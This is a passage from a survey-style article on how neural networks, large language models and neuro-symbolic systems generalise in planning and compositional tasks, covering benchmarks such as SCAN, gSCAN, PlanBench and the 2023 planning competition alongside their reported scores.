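T5's 75% success rate with ten blocks corresponds to an error rate of about 3.4% per move. At that error rate, it would solve a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 127 moves, only about 1% of the time. The maze networks can avoid this kind of failure because recall lets later iterations repair earlier mistakes, whereas T5 receives only its own last state and the goal.

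An external memory can help with long solutions, but it doesn't make training reliable. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) gave transformers and recurrent models a memory tool and trained them on small Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Their success on larger puzzles depended heavily on the random seed, even with the same design and training data.

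## Following new combinations of known instructions

A problem can be new without being larger than the training problems. For example, a robot may have learned to push boxes and to walk cautiously without ever having pushed a box cautiously. Compositional generalisation means handling such new combinations of familiar parts correctly. Researchers often study it with written instructions, because they can choose exactly which combinations to leave out of the training data.

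### SCAN and the word "jump"

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates commands in simplified English into actions. SCAN has no map and no obstacles, so it tests whether a network can assemble a plan from a description, not whether it can find one. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, such as these:

| Command | Actions |
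|---|---|
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| walk after run | RUN WALK |

They trained recurrent networks in 180 configurations. When they held out a random 20% of the commands, the best networks got 99.8% of them right. Two other splits were much harder:

- In the **length split**, the training set has every command that takes up to 22 actions, and the test commands take 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8%.
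- In the **"jump" split**, "jump" occurs in training only as a command on its own, while the other verbs occur in all combinations. The test commands are ones like "jump twice". The best score was 1.2%.

*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) added the "around right" split, where training includes "around left" and "opposite right" but never "around right".

When Lake and Baroni repeated the "jump" experiment with "turn left", the networks scored 90.3%. The action LTURN also occurs in the answers to "walk left" and many other commands, so it appeared in many positions during training, whereas JUMP appeared only alone. The networks' internal vectors reflect this difference. The similarity between "run" and "look" is 0.73 (1 would mean the vectors point in the same direction), but the similarity between "jump" and its nearest neighbour is at most 0.15.

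Lake and Baroni concede that the data may give a network too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added a few composed "jump" commands to the training set. With 8 of these commands, the network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A learner with the rule "for *x* twice, write the translation of *x* two times" would not have needed the added examples.

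### Making the verbs interchangeable

A designer can build this kind of rule into a network. Jonathan Gordon and colleagues designed one in which swapping "walk" and "jump" in the command always swaps WALK and JUMP in the answer. The network in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) has a less explicit rule for the verbs. It processes word order separately from word meanings.

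Meta-learning changes the training, not the network. In Brenden Lake's 2019 version, the training program reassigns the four verbs to the four actions in every practice episode, so "jump" may mean WALK in one episode and RUN in the next. The network sees some examples of the current meanings and then carries out other commands. Memorising what "jump" means doesn't help, so the network has to learn rules that work for any verb. In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023), Lake and Baroni extended this approach by training a standard transformer on many small artificial grammars.

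Such a network contains no symbolic rules, but its designers still supply knowledge through the training data. The program that generates the episodes treats the four verbs as equivalent, and the network learns this equivalence from the episodes.

Swapping verbs did not help the 2019 meta-learning network with longer answers. It scored 99.95% on the "jump" split but only 16.6% on the length split, according to *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2020).

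### A stack machine with a neural controller

Chen and colleagues' stack machine solves both. A neural controller chooses among seven operations, and a program carries them out exactly. For "jump twice", the controller reads "jump", replaces it with JUMP, reads "twice" and joins two copies of the result. At each step, its only inputs are the next word, the top two levels of the stack and a small memory. The program stores the rest of a long answer, so the controller never has to.

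Nobody labels the correct operations, so during training a program searches for a series of operations that produces the right answer, starting with short commands. The machine could always read the whole command and write the whole answer in a single step, but that would make it an ordinary sequence model. The search therefore favours solutions that build the answer from parts.

The machine also needs to learn which words behave alike. "Jump around right thrice" takes 24 actions, so it can't occur in the training set for the length split, but "jump around right twice" can. A controller might learn the right order for "twice" and still apply "thrice" too early. It would then turn right three times and jump, and do all of this four times, for 16 actions. Both readings fit all the training commands. To settle which is right, Chen and colleagues put words in the same category when they lead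 to the same series of operations, which groups "twice" with "thrice". Without these categories, accuracy fell to about 20% in three of five runs.

Here are scores that Chen and colleagues and Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Symbolic Recursive Machine for Systematic Generalization*, collected, in per cent:

| Method | Length | "Around right" | "Jump" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 19.6 | – | 0.0 |
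| Convolutional network | 0.0 | 56.7 | 69.2 |
| Recurrent network with a neural stack | 17.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Separate syntax and meaning | 15.2 | 28.9 | 91.0 |
| Built-in verb swapping | 15.9 | 92.0 | 99.1 |
| Meta-learning (2019) | 16.6 | 98.7 | 99.95 |
| Stack machine | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recursive machine | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The network with a neural stack is a useful control because it has a stack but must learn to operate it through approximate, continuous steps. It fails on every split. In another test, Chen and colleagues trained their machine to parse computer programs of about 10 tokens, and it parsed programs of 5,000 tokens without error. Every purely neural model scored zero at that length.

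### Whether the machines only fit the benchmark

These perfect scores are less impressive if the designers built machines that match SCAN's grammar. Chen and colleagues raise this objection against a rival system that also scores 100% on SCAN. That system searches only grammars with 4 to 9 rules for single words and 3 to 7 rules for combining them, much like SCAN's own grammar.

Li and colleagues apply the same objection to the stack machine. They adapted its code to two benchmarks, PCFG (string-editing commands) and HINT (handwritten arithmetic), and it scored about 0 on both. Although the adaptation was made by a rival team, they give a structural reason for the failure on PCFG: the machine's operations can't represent functions that take two arguments.

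Their own recursive machine is meant as an answer. It has three learned parts, which work on a handwritten 2 + 3 × 9 as follows:

1. A neural network reads the image as a series of symbols.
2. A neural parser arranges the symbols in a tree, with 3 and 9 below "×", and 2 and "×" below "+".
3. Each symbol has a small program that computes its value from the values below it. "×" gives 27, and "+" then gives 29.

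In training, the machine receives only the final answers. If its answer is wrong, a search makes small changes to the symbols, the tree or the programs until the answer is right, and the three parts then train on the corrected version. On SCAN, the machine learned on its own that "jump" and "run" play the same role.

The same design scored 100% on PCFG, both on new combinations of functions and on commands with more functions than in training. On handwritten HINT expressions that were longer and had larger values than those in training, it scored 58.2%, compared with 19.0% for a transformer. With clean symbols instead of handwriting, the scores were 77.6% and 22.4%.

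This is a good reply to the narrow form of the objection, because no one gave the recursive machine SCAN's word classes or PCFG's functions. It is weaker against a broader form, because the machine treats every input as a tree and computes each symbol's value only from the values below it, which is also how the answers in SCAN, PCFG and HINT are computed. Li and colleagues also prove that their machine can represent any finite set of examples, but the proof builds a lookup table, which wouldn't generalise. They expect difficulties where a sentence has several valid meanings, because their programs are deterministic.

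On PCFG, a transformer with an improved design scored 96% on new combinations and 85% on longer commands. The symbolic advantage was 4 points on new combinations and 15 on longer commands, compared with 80 on SCAN's length split.

According to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), networks made of separate modules can need far fewer examples when the modules match the structure of the task. An inductive bias should arguably provide this match, but someone has to know the task's structure in advance.

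### When the meaning depends on the map

Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, argue that methods for SCAN largely exploit artefacts of that benchmark. In their benchmark, gSCAN, commands refer to objects on a grid. Swapping two words in a command can change the whole route, and the same command requires different actions on different grids. For example, in "walk to the small circle", whether a circle counts as small depends on the other circles.

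The network receives the command and a symbolic description of a 6 by 6 grid, and has to write the complete series of actions. More than 300,000 training examples serve for all the tests except the one on length, which has its own training set and a 12 by 12 grid. Ruis and colleagues tested a recurrent network that also reads the grid. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, then tried a transformer in which words can attend to grid cells and grid cells to words. The scores are percentages of fully correct action series:

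| What training leaves out | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing systematic | 97.7 | 99.95 |
| Phrases that call a yellow square "yellow" | 55.0 | 99.9 |
| Red squares as targets | 23.5 | 99.3 |
| Circles of size 2 described as "small" | 35.0 | 99.0 |
| Pushing squares of size 3 | 92.5 | 99.98 |
| Targets to the south-west | 0 | 0 |
| "Cautiously", except for one example | 0 | 0 |
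| "While spinning" together with "pull" | 22.7 | 22.2 |
| Series of more than 15 actions | 2.1 | not tested |

A general-purpose transformer therefore solved all the splits that depend on finding the right object, without any symbolic rules. An earlier method, which creates new training examples by exchanging parts of existing ones, had raised the score on red squares to 78.8% but didn't help with yellow squares.

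The unsolved splits mostly require new sequences of actions. In the "while spinning" split, the transformer's agent ended on the correct square 88% of the time, but usually without making the right movements on the way. When the target was to the south-west, the agent often reached the correct row or column but never both. An agent that faces east can reach such a target with three left turns spread over the route, a pattern that appears in no training example. The "cautiously" split is arguably unfair with only one example, but the recurrent network still scored just 4.6% with 50 examples. On the length split, it scored 19.3% when the sequence was one action longer than in training and below 1% when it was three or more actions longer.

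Qiu and colleagues also wrote new commands, such as "walk to the blue square south-west of the red circle", and left the south-west relation out of training. Their transformer scored 49.5%. Removing the attention between words and cells raised the score to 87.1% but lowered the scores on the original splits.

### Networks assembled from the sentence

An intermediate approach builds a new network for each command from reusable parts. Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020), in *Deep compositional robotic planners that follow natural language commands*, train one small network for each word. For "pick up the orange ball", a standard parser identifies which words belong together, and a program connects the networks for those words in the same way. Each network passes on an attention map, an image that highlights relevant parts of the scene. Because all the networks use this format, "orange" can work with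 a noun it never accompanied in training.

The assembled network guides a classical planner for a simulated robot. The planner grows a tree of possible movements by repeatedly picking a random point and extending the nearest branch towards it. The network influences which branch grows and in what direction, but has less influence when its confidence is low. It also estimates whether a position completes the command. In an unfamiliar situation, the planner can fall back on ordinary search.

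Kuo and colleagues trained on single commands and then tested sequences of commands and new difficulties. The table gives success rates:

| Test | Assembled network, no planner | Planner, unconnected word networks | Planner, assembled network | Planner, perfect goal recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One command | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Two commands | 0 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Three commands | 0 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
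| New fixed obstacles | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Objects in cups with lids | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Door with a push button | 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The comparisons separate the effects of two kinds of supplied structure. Adding the planner raises success with new obstacles from 0.12 to 0.52. Connecting the word networks according to the sentence raises it from 0.32 to 0.52 and almost triples success on two commands, but doesn't help with the door.

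If each command succeeded independently with probability 0.58, two would succeed with probability 0.58² ≈ 0.34 and three with 0.58³ ≈ 0.20. The result for two commands matches this prediction, so combining them adds no difficulty. The result for three is half the predicted rate. The search limit may be responsible, because the planner could try 600 positions regardless of the number of commands. The version with perfect goal recognition, which doesn't have to learn what the words mean, did about as badly.

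Longer single commands gave a similar picture. Success was 0.72 for commands with two concepts and 0.50 for those with five or six. (The text puts the training maximum at four concepts, while a caption implies two, so the size of the extrapolation is uncertain.)

Kuo and colleagues also applied assembled networks to gSCAN. In the comparison by Qiu and colleagues, their network scored 11.5% on targets to the south-west, where the transformer scored 0. But it scored only 67.7% on red squares and 21.0% on spinning while pulling. Giving a network the structure of the sentence doesn't by itself enable it to produce unfamiliar series of actions. A search-based planner that knew the target square could supply the route to the south-west targets.

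### Scale and varied data

More recently, researchers have studied whether plain networks can manage without such structure if they get enough suitable data. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained simple feedforward networks on artificial tasks, each combining a few modules from a larger set. In one experiment, the modules are reward functions in a grid world, and the network must act well under a combination of rewards that was absent from training.

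With enough training tasks, networks generalised to the held-out combinations, and larger networks did better. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible combinations. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the networks predicted the held-out tasks almost perfectly, even when they had to infer a task from examples. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network.

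They name conditions on the training data:

- Every module has to occur.
- No group of modules may occur only in isolation from the rest.
- No module may be very rare. Having a few very common ones does no harm.

SCAN's "jump" split breaks the second condition. Lake and Baroni made "jump" common, at about 10% of all training presentations, but never showed it with another word. Redhardt and colleagues show that when modules are isolated like this, different rules can fit the same training data. Adding composed "jump" commands to SCAN's training data would therefore have helped, whereas repeating "jump" alone could not.

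The "around right" split meets the condition, since "around" and "right" both occur with other words, yet standard recurrent networks scored only 2.5%. One possible reason is that SCAN has just two directions, so "around" occurs with only one besides "right". Work on images supports this explanation. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reports accuracy drops of 27% to 95% on unseen combinations. Adding more images of the same combinations was not enough to prevent these drops, but networks generalised better when the number of different concept values increased, even with a data set of the same size.

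Providing enough variety can still take a lot of data. Qiu and colleagues' transformer began to do much worse on most gSCAN splits when they cut the training set below about 40%, or 144,000 examples, even though the language has a very small vocabulary. Architecture also helps. Redhardt and colleagues found that transformers needed less data than simpler networks, and *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports that a network designed to keep attributes such as colour and shape separate scored an average of 23 percentage points higher than ordinary networks on unseen combinations.

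These results concern combinations about as large as those in training, so they don't show how to solve SCAN's length split. They also come from artificial data, where the researchers know all the modules. Redhardt and colleagues point out that with real data, nobody can easily check whether the training set covers all the modules.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) studies this problem for language models. In its theory, a model can recombine skills only if it has learned them as separate skills during training. A model that has learned whole solutions as templates can use them only in the contexts where it learned them.

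In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), language models learned by trial and error to solve Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. The models could still produce the pattern A/B+C and the four-number patterns that extend it, even though all of these were left out of training. They also solved puzzles with more numbers than in training, although with six numbers they found a solution within 32 attempts only about 40% of the time. Success depended on the shape of the calculation as well as its length. The paper's proposed explanation is a "lookahead bottleneck", meaning that the models struggle when an early step depends on parts of the calculation they have yet to work out.

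## Large language models on planning problems, alone and with a solver

Whether a problem is out-of-distribution depends on the training data. Bansal and colleagues knew that no training maze was larger than 9 by 9, and Lake and Baroni knew which training commands contained "jump". Outsiders who test a large language model such as GPT-5 don't have this information. Its training text almost certainly includes descriptions of Blocksworld, solved examples and the source code of planners, but outsiders can't tell how many blocks the largest example had.

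### Tests for a model with unknown training data

Testers can limit, but not rule out, a model's use of remembered material. They can generate new problems, which makes a memorised answer unlikely, although the kind of problem may still be familiar. They can make the problems much larger than most published examples, though the model may have read a procedure that works at any size. They can also write a new domain or replace all the names in an old one.

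Renaming is easy in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the standard file format for planning problems. A domain file describes the actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. In Blocksworld, a tester could change "stack" to "qv", "holding" to "mk" and "clear" to "tz" in both files. The action qv(x, y) would then require mk(x) and tz(y), just as stack(x, y) requires holding(x) and clear(y). Every plan for the old problem has a counterpart in the new one. A classical planner does equally well on both, but a language model can no longer use what it knows about stacking things.

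PlanBench, a benchmark that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, includes Mystery Blocksworld, a renamed version of the Blocksworld domain. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) says these problems test whether models use common-sense knowledge to plan, and how much worse they do when that knowledge is hidden. The ordinary Blocksworld problems in that paper's PlanBench data have only three to five blocks, but early models did badly even on problems like these. According to *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026), they performed near chance on standard domains and failed completely after renaming.

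Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the names gradually. They gave the same 40 Blocksworld problems to Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, with more of the predicate and action names replaced each time:

| Names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The shortest plans stayed the same length throughout, so problem size can't explain the drop from 67.5% to 40.0%. With only 40 problems, that is a drop from 27 solved to 16, and the small differences between neighbouring rows mean little.

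### Frontier models against a classical planner

In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) compared three language models with the classical planner LAMA on much harder problems. They generated 360 new ones in eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 planning competition.

Each prompt contained the domain and problem files, a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. The models therefore received every action's preconditions and effects in writing, whereas transformers trained only on planning data, such as PlanGPT, had to infer them from plans. The models had one attempt per problem and no tools, and a separate program checked their plans. LAMA had 30 minutes per problem. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 45 in each domain for LAMA and two of the models:

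| Domain | Largest problem | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 477 blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 | 21 | 28 |
| Childsnack | 284 children | 18 | 38 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
| Floortile | 899 tiles | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Miconic | 470 passengers | 45 | 35 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Rovers | 29 rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| Sokoban | 78 boxes | 21 | 15 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
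| Spanner | 474 spanners | 15 | 45 | 38 | 30 | 39 |
| Transport | 49 vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 | 22 | 27 |
| **Total** | | **204** | **205** | **152** | **155** | **146** |

GPT-5 solved one more problem than LAMA overall, but LAMA did better in five of the eight domains. GPT-5's lead comes from Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children with allergies, and Spanner, where an agent collects spanners and tightens nuts at a gate. Picking up every spanner on the way and then tightening the nuts solves Spanner problems of any size, and a language model can follow this recipe without searching.

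Several of the language models' valid plans had more than 500 actions. If a model got 1% of its actions wrong, a plan of that length would succeed less than 1% of the time, so the error rate on these problems was probably much lower.

GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems after renaming, and the third model, DeepSeek R1, solved 93 instead of 157. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 9 fewer in total, with 23 more in four domains and 32 fewer in the other four. Meaningless names are unlikely to make Blocksworld easier, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Gemini also wrote much longer chains of reasoning for the renamed problems.

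Corrêa and colleagues later tested newer models in a revised version of their paper, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 problems, compared with 234 for the best classical planner. It solved 231 when the names in the problems were replaced with random strings. However, it recognised four of the renamed domains, and a model that recognises Blocksworld, for example, can use what it learned about Blocksworld in training. A good score after renaming is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning from the rules alone than it seems.

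### Environments with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, uses interactive environments that are new to the model, which has to find out how each one works by acting in it. Humans can solve all the environments. The April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. In September 2026, the foundation's page *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra.

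The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the environment). With a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the same model scored 99.9%.

The rise since March shows that the early failures didn't reflect a permanent limit of language models. It is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because developers may have trained newer models on similar environments. The scores also don't show how performance changes when an environment grows but its rules stay the same.

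### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Puzzles with adjustable size test this more directly. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, used them to study reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models' accuracy collapsed as puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing grew, and their chains of thought became shorter once the puzzles were too hard for them. Giving them the solution algorithm did not improve their performance.

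Critics objected that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains that N pairs can cross in a boat with k seats only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. With three seats, five pairs can cross but six can't, so a model that fails to solve the puzzle with six pairs has not made a mistake.

Another objection was to the length of the answers. Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves, which would fill more than 160,000 tokens even at five tokens per move. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test that instead asked models to write a short program that prints the moves. Several did so with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens. The *Comment* also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while Blocksworld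 offers many possible actions at each step.

The program test shows that the models could write a general solution to Tower of Hanoi, but this is weak evidence of planning. The puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have reproduced a program from their training data.

In reply, a later version of *The Illusion of Thinking* points out that most models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs. That puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve, so neither objection applies to it. Small errors adding up are also an unlikely cause, because a model that got 1% of its moves wrong would still complete all 11 about 90% of the time. The Apple researchers also repeated the test in which the model is given the algorithm, this time on Checkers Jumping, which is less familiar than Tower of Hanoi and needs fewer moves. They report that the results support their original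 finding.

The criticism therefore does not overturn the findings that models, at least those of mid-2025, failed on small River Crossing puzzles and did not benefit from being given an algorithm. Their collapse on long Tower of Hanoi puzzles is harder to interpret. Later that year, Corrêa and colleagues found that models could write plans of more than 500 actions, which is evidence against a general inability to produce long correct sequences.

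### Choosing examples by their plans

The solved examples in a prompt can affect how well a model plans. Researchers often choose them at random or by how closely their descriptions match that of the new problem. But problems with similar descriptions can need very different plans. In a pile of 100 blocks, numbered from the top, "put b1 on the table" requires moving one block, while "put b99 on the table" requires moving 99.

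Zhao, Sedghi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Planning with Action Sequence Similarity*, compare plans instead. If L is the length of the longest unbroken run of actions that plans A and B share, their similarity is

$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{L^2}{|A|\,|B|}.$$

The measure ignores the objects. For example, the plans "unstack, put-down, pick-up, stack" and "pick-up, stack, pick-up, stack" share a run of two actions, so their similarity is 4/16 = 0.25.

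The plan for a new problem is unknown, so the method starts with a draft:

1. The model writes a plan using randomly chosen examples.
2. A program ranks all the available examples by how similar their plans are to this draft.
3. The program groups similar examples together and takes only a few from each group, to avoid near-duplicates.
4. The model writes a new plan using the selected examples.

The draft can contain mistakes and still lead to useful examples. In Blocksworld and the grid domain Minigrid, choosing examples by description did worse than choosing them at random. When the examples were simple and the test problems harder, choosing examples by plan similarity raised accuracy by about 24 percentage points over random choice.

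The shift in this result is between the examples in the prompt and the test problem. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, may have seen harder problems in training, so the gain doesn't measure extrapolation beyond its training data. The method also requires a collection of solved problems.

### Proposals with a verifier

LLM-Modulo, which Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds an external program that checks the model's plans:

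1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. The verifier carries it out step by step, using the true preconditions and effects.
3. If an action is illegal or the final state misses the goal, the verifier reports the error.
4. The model proposes a new plan, and the loop continues until a plan passes or the attempts run out.

The verifier is external because, according to *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, language models can't reliably check their own plans.

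With a correct verifier, the system never accepts an invalid plan, but it may not find a valid one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance of success within n attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If each attempt independently has probability q of producing a valid plan, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one when q = 0.2, but only a 1% chance when q = 0.001. Feedback can improve later attempts, but if q falls far enough on larger problems, the verifier will mostly reject plans. Someone also has to provide the verifier with a correct transition function, which describes what the actions do.

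### Translation for a solver

In LLM+P, a system from 2023, the language model doesn't plan at all. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The language model translates a description in ordinary language into a PDDL problem file.
2. A classical planner searches for a plan.
3. A final step turns the plan back into ordinary language.

The planner can handle more objects than the translation examples contain, as long as the translation is correct and the search doesn't become too large. Translation errors can be obvious or hidden. If the model leaves out the fact that the hand is empty, the planner may find no legal first action. If the request is to put a on b and b on c, but the problem file contains only the goal on(a, b), the planner returns a valid plan for the wrong problem, and a verifier that uses the same file will accept it.

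Later systems try to repair the files. *Training the Orchestrator* describes one in which separate agents handle tasks such as correcting syntax and object types, and a language model decides which agent to call next. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested such a system on four PlanBench data sets, including Mystery Blocksworld. With the agents, GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three sets and more than 90% in the fourth, much better than alone. The average for GPT-5-mini rose from 76.6% to 91.6%. But Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% with or without the agents, so a solver may add little when the model already does well on the test problems.

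### LOOP and its baselines

Virwani and Suryawanshi (2025), in *LOOP*, also have a language model write PDDL files and revise them after feedback from a planner. Their system adds 13 components, including graph neural networks and a memory of earlier solutions. They tested it with GPT-4 on six domains and built their own versions of the systems they compared it with. In Tree-of-Thoughts, one of these systems, the model explores several partial solutions. The success rates, in per cent, were:

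| Domain | Language model alone | Tree-of-Thoughts | LLM+P | LOOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 15 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| Grippers | 35 | 10 | 95 | 90 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Storage | 0 | 0 | 85 | 80 |
| Rovers | 25 | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Satellite | 40 | 10 | 50 | 85 |
| **Average** | **19.2** | **3.3** | **55.0** | **85.8** |

Most of LOOP's lead over LLM+P comes from Floortile, Rovers and Satellite. LLM+P did slightly better in Grippers and Storage, and the overall difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.078).

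The LLM+P baseline may also be unusually weak. Virwani and Suryawanshi attribute its failures partly to missing preconditions and effects in the files it generated. These belong in the domain file, but the language model in LLM+P normally writes only the problem file, so their version apparently required the model to define the actions too.

A second table in the paper gives the full system's success rate as 82.1%, not 85.8%. The example of an "optimal" plan, for six blocks, has 12 actions, but the shortest legal plan has 20. The example is illegal under the usual Blocksworld rules because its second action picks up a block while the hand still holds another. Virwani and Suryawanshi also don't separate smaller training problems from larger test problems, so the scores aren't evidence about extrapolation to larger problems.

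### A planner above a decision transformer

A solver can also choose subgoals and leave the individual moves to a neural network. *Hierarchical Neuro-Symbolic Decision Transformer* (Baheri and Alm, 2025) uses this design in grid worlds with keys and locked doors. A search program first finds a legal order of subgoals, such as fetching a key and then opening a door. A decision transformer, which predicts the next action from recent states and actions, then carries out each subgoal.

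On a 5 by 5 grid with one key and one door, both this system and a decision transformer without a planner often succeeded, though this system took fewer steps. With several keys, doors and items, the decision transformer had a success rate at or near zero, while this system had moderate success.

Baheri and Alm varied only the probability that a move fails. They report no tests on larger grids or new layouts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the design generalises to either. The two systems also had different information. In the combined system, the search program has the rules for keys and doors, and the training data label each subgoal. The other transformer learned from attempts in which the agent picked things up and opened doors at random, and few of these may have reached the exit in the harder environment.

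Their theory also doesn't promise reliability on long plans. For a plan with K subgoals, the bound on the loss in expected reward is

$$\frac{\epsilon_{\mathrm{sym}} + K\delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{K\eta_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here ε_sym measures how far the symbolic plan is from the best one, δ is the error in the planner's cost estimate for each subgoal, η_max is the largest error in carrying out a subgoal, and γ is the weight of later rewards. If the errors per subgoal stay the same, doubling the number of subgoals doubles the terms with δ and η_max.

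### Heuristics written once for a whole domain

A language model can also write a program that solves every problem in a domain, such as the short Tower of Hanoi program, which prints a solution for any number of disks. But a program written by a model can still contain a rule that works only at familiar sizes, like the column-10 rule in the grid game.

Heuristics generated by a language model leave more of the search to a planner. A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal, and the planner uses this estimate to decide which states to explore first. A simple heuristic for Blocksworld counts the blocks that still have to move and multiplies by two, because each has to be picked up and put down. This heuristic is admissible, meaning it never exceeds the true distance. With an admissible heuristic, a suitable search method is guaranteed to return a shortest plan.

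In *LeanPlan* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic for each domain and a proof that the heuristic is admissible, and a computer checks the proof. LeanPlan solved 281 of 900 problems from the 2023 planning competition, while Scorpion, a leading planner for finding shortest plans, solved 221. The hard test problems had 2.5 to 57 times as many objects as the largest training problem in their domain. LeanPlan also solved 67 of 270 problems in three new domains, compared with 51 for Scorpion. These domains were not public before the experiments, so GPT-5.6 Sol can't have learned them from public training text.

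This is strong evidence that a language model can write knowledge that stays useful on larger problems. However, the proof doesn't guarantee that a heuristic is useful, because one that always returns zero is admissible but gives the planner no guidance. LeanPlan left 619 of the competition problems unsolved, but it had to find shortest plans, so its score isn't comparable with those in the study by Corrêa and colleagues.

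### The cases for scale and for solvers

Supporters of scale expect planning to improve with larger models, longer reasoning and better software around the model. The progress from PlanBench's early results to Gemini 3.1 Pro supports this view. Its supporters can also argue, as *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* does, that some apparent failures of reasoning come from the required answer format.

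But scale may not improve every part of planning equally. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,040 questions to open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about single steps, such as which actions are legal, but made little difference to answers about whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts every successful plan must make true along the way.

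The statistical model that best balanced fit and simplicity has two abilities, and the probability of a correct answer is

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1-b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2-b_2).$$

θ₁ and θ₂ are a language model's abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties, and σ converts each difference between ability and difficulty into a probability. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.20, the chance of a correct answer is 19%, and raising the first to 1 increases it only to 20%. The models in this study are probably much smaller than frontier models, so the second ability may still improve at larger scales.

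Supporters of external solvers argue that language models can't plan reliably on their own and should be paired with formal verifiers. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* goes further and attributes recent progress to world knowledge instead of symbolic search, because renaming still lowers scores. That claim looks too strong for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost only about 6% of its solved problems after renaming. However, the model recognised half the domains, so it may still have relied on world knowledge.

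A correct classical planner returns only valid plans, whereas a language model's plan needs checking however good the model becomes. This advantage is clearest when a formal description of the problem already exists. In another experiment, Debnath and colleagues sent some problems to Qwen and the rest to a symbolic planner. The planner could solve all of them, so sending a problem to Qwen could not raise the success rate and might lower it. When a problem is stated in ordinary language, a person or a program first has to translate it into a formal description, and better language models should make fewer translation errors.

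Classical planners are also much cheaper to run. Corrêa and colleagues ran LAMA on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, and they estimate that DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Their GPT-5 experiments cost about $100, or roughly 14 cents per problem if that total covers both the original and the renamed versions. A generated heuristic avoids most of this cost, because the planner can reuse it for every later problem in the domain without calling the language model again.

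## When the rules or the symbols are themselves learned

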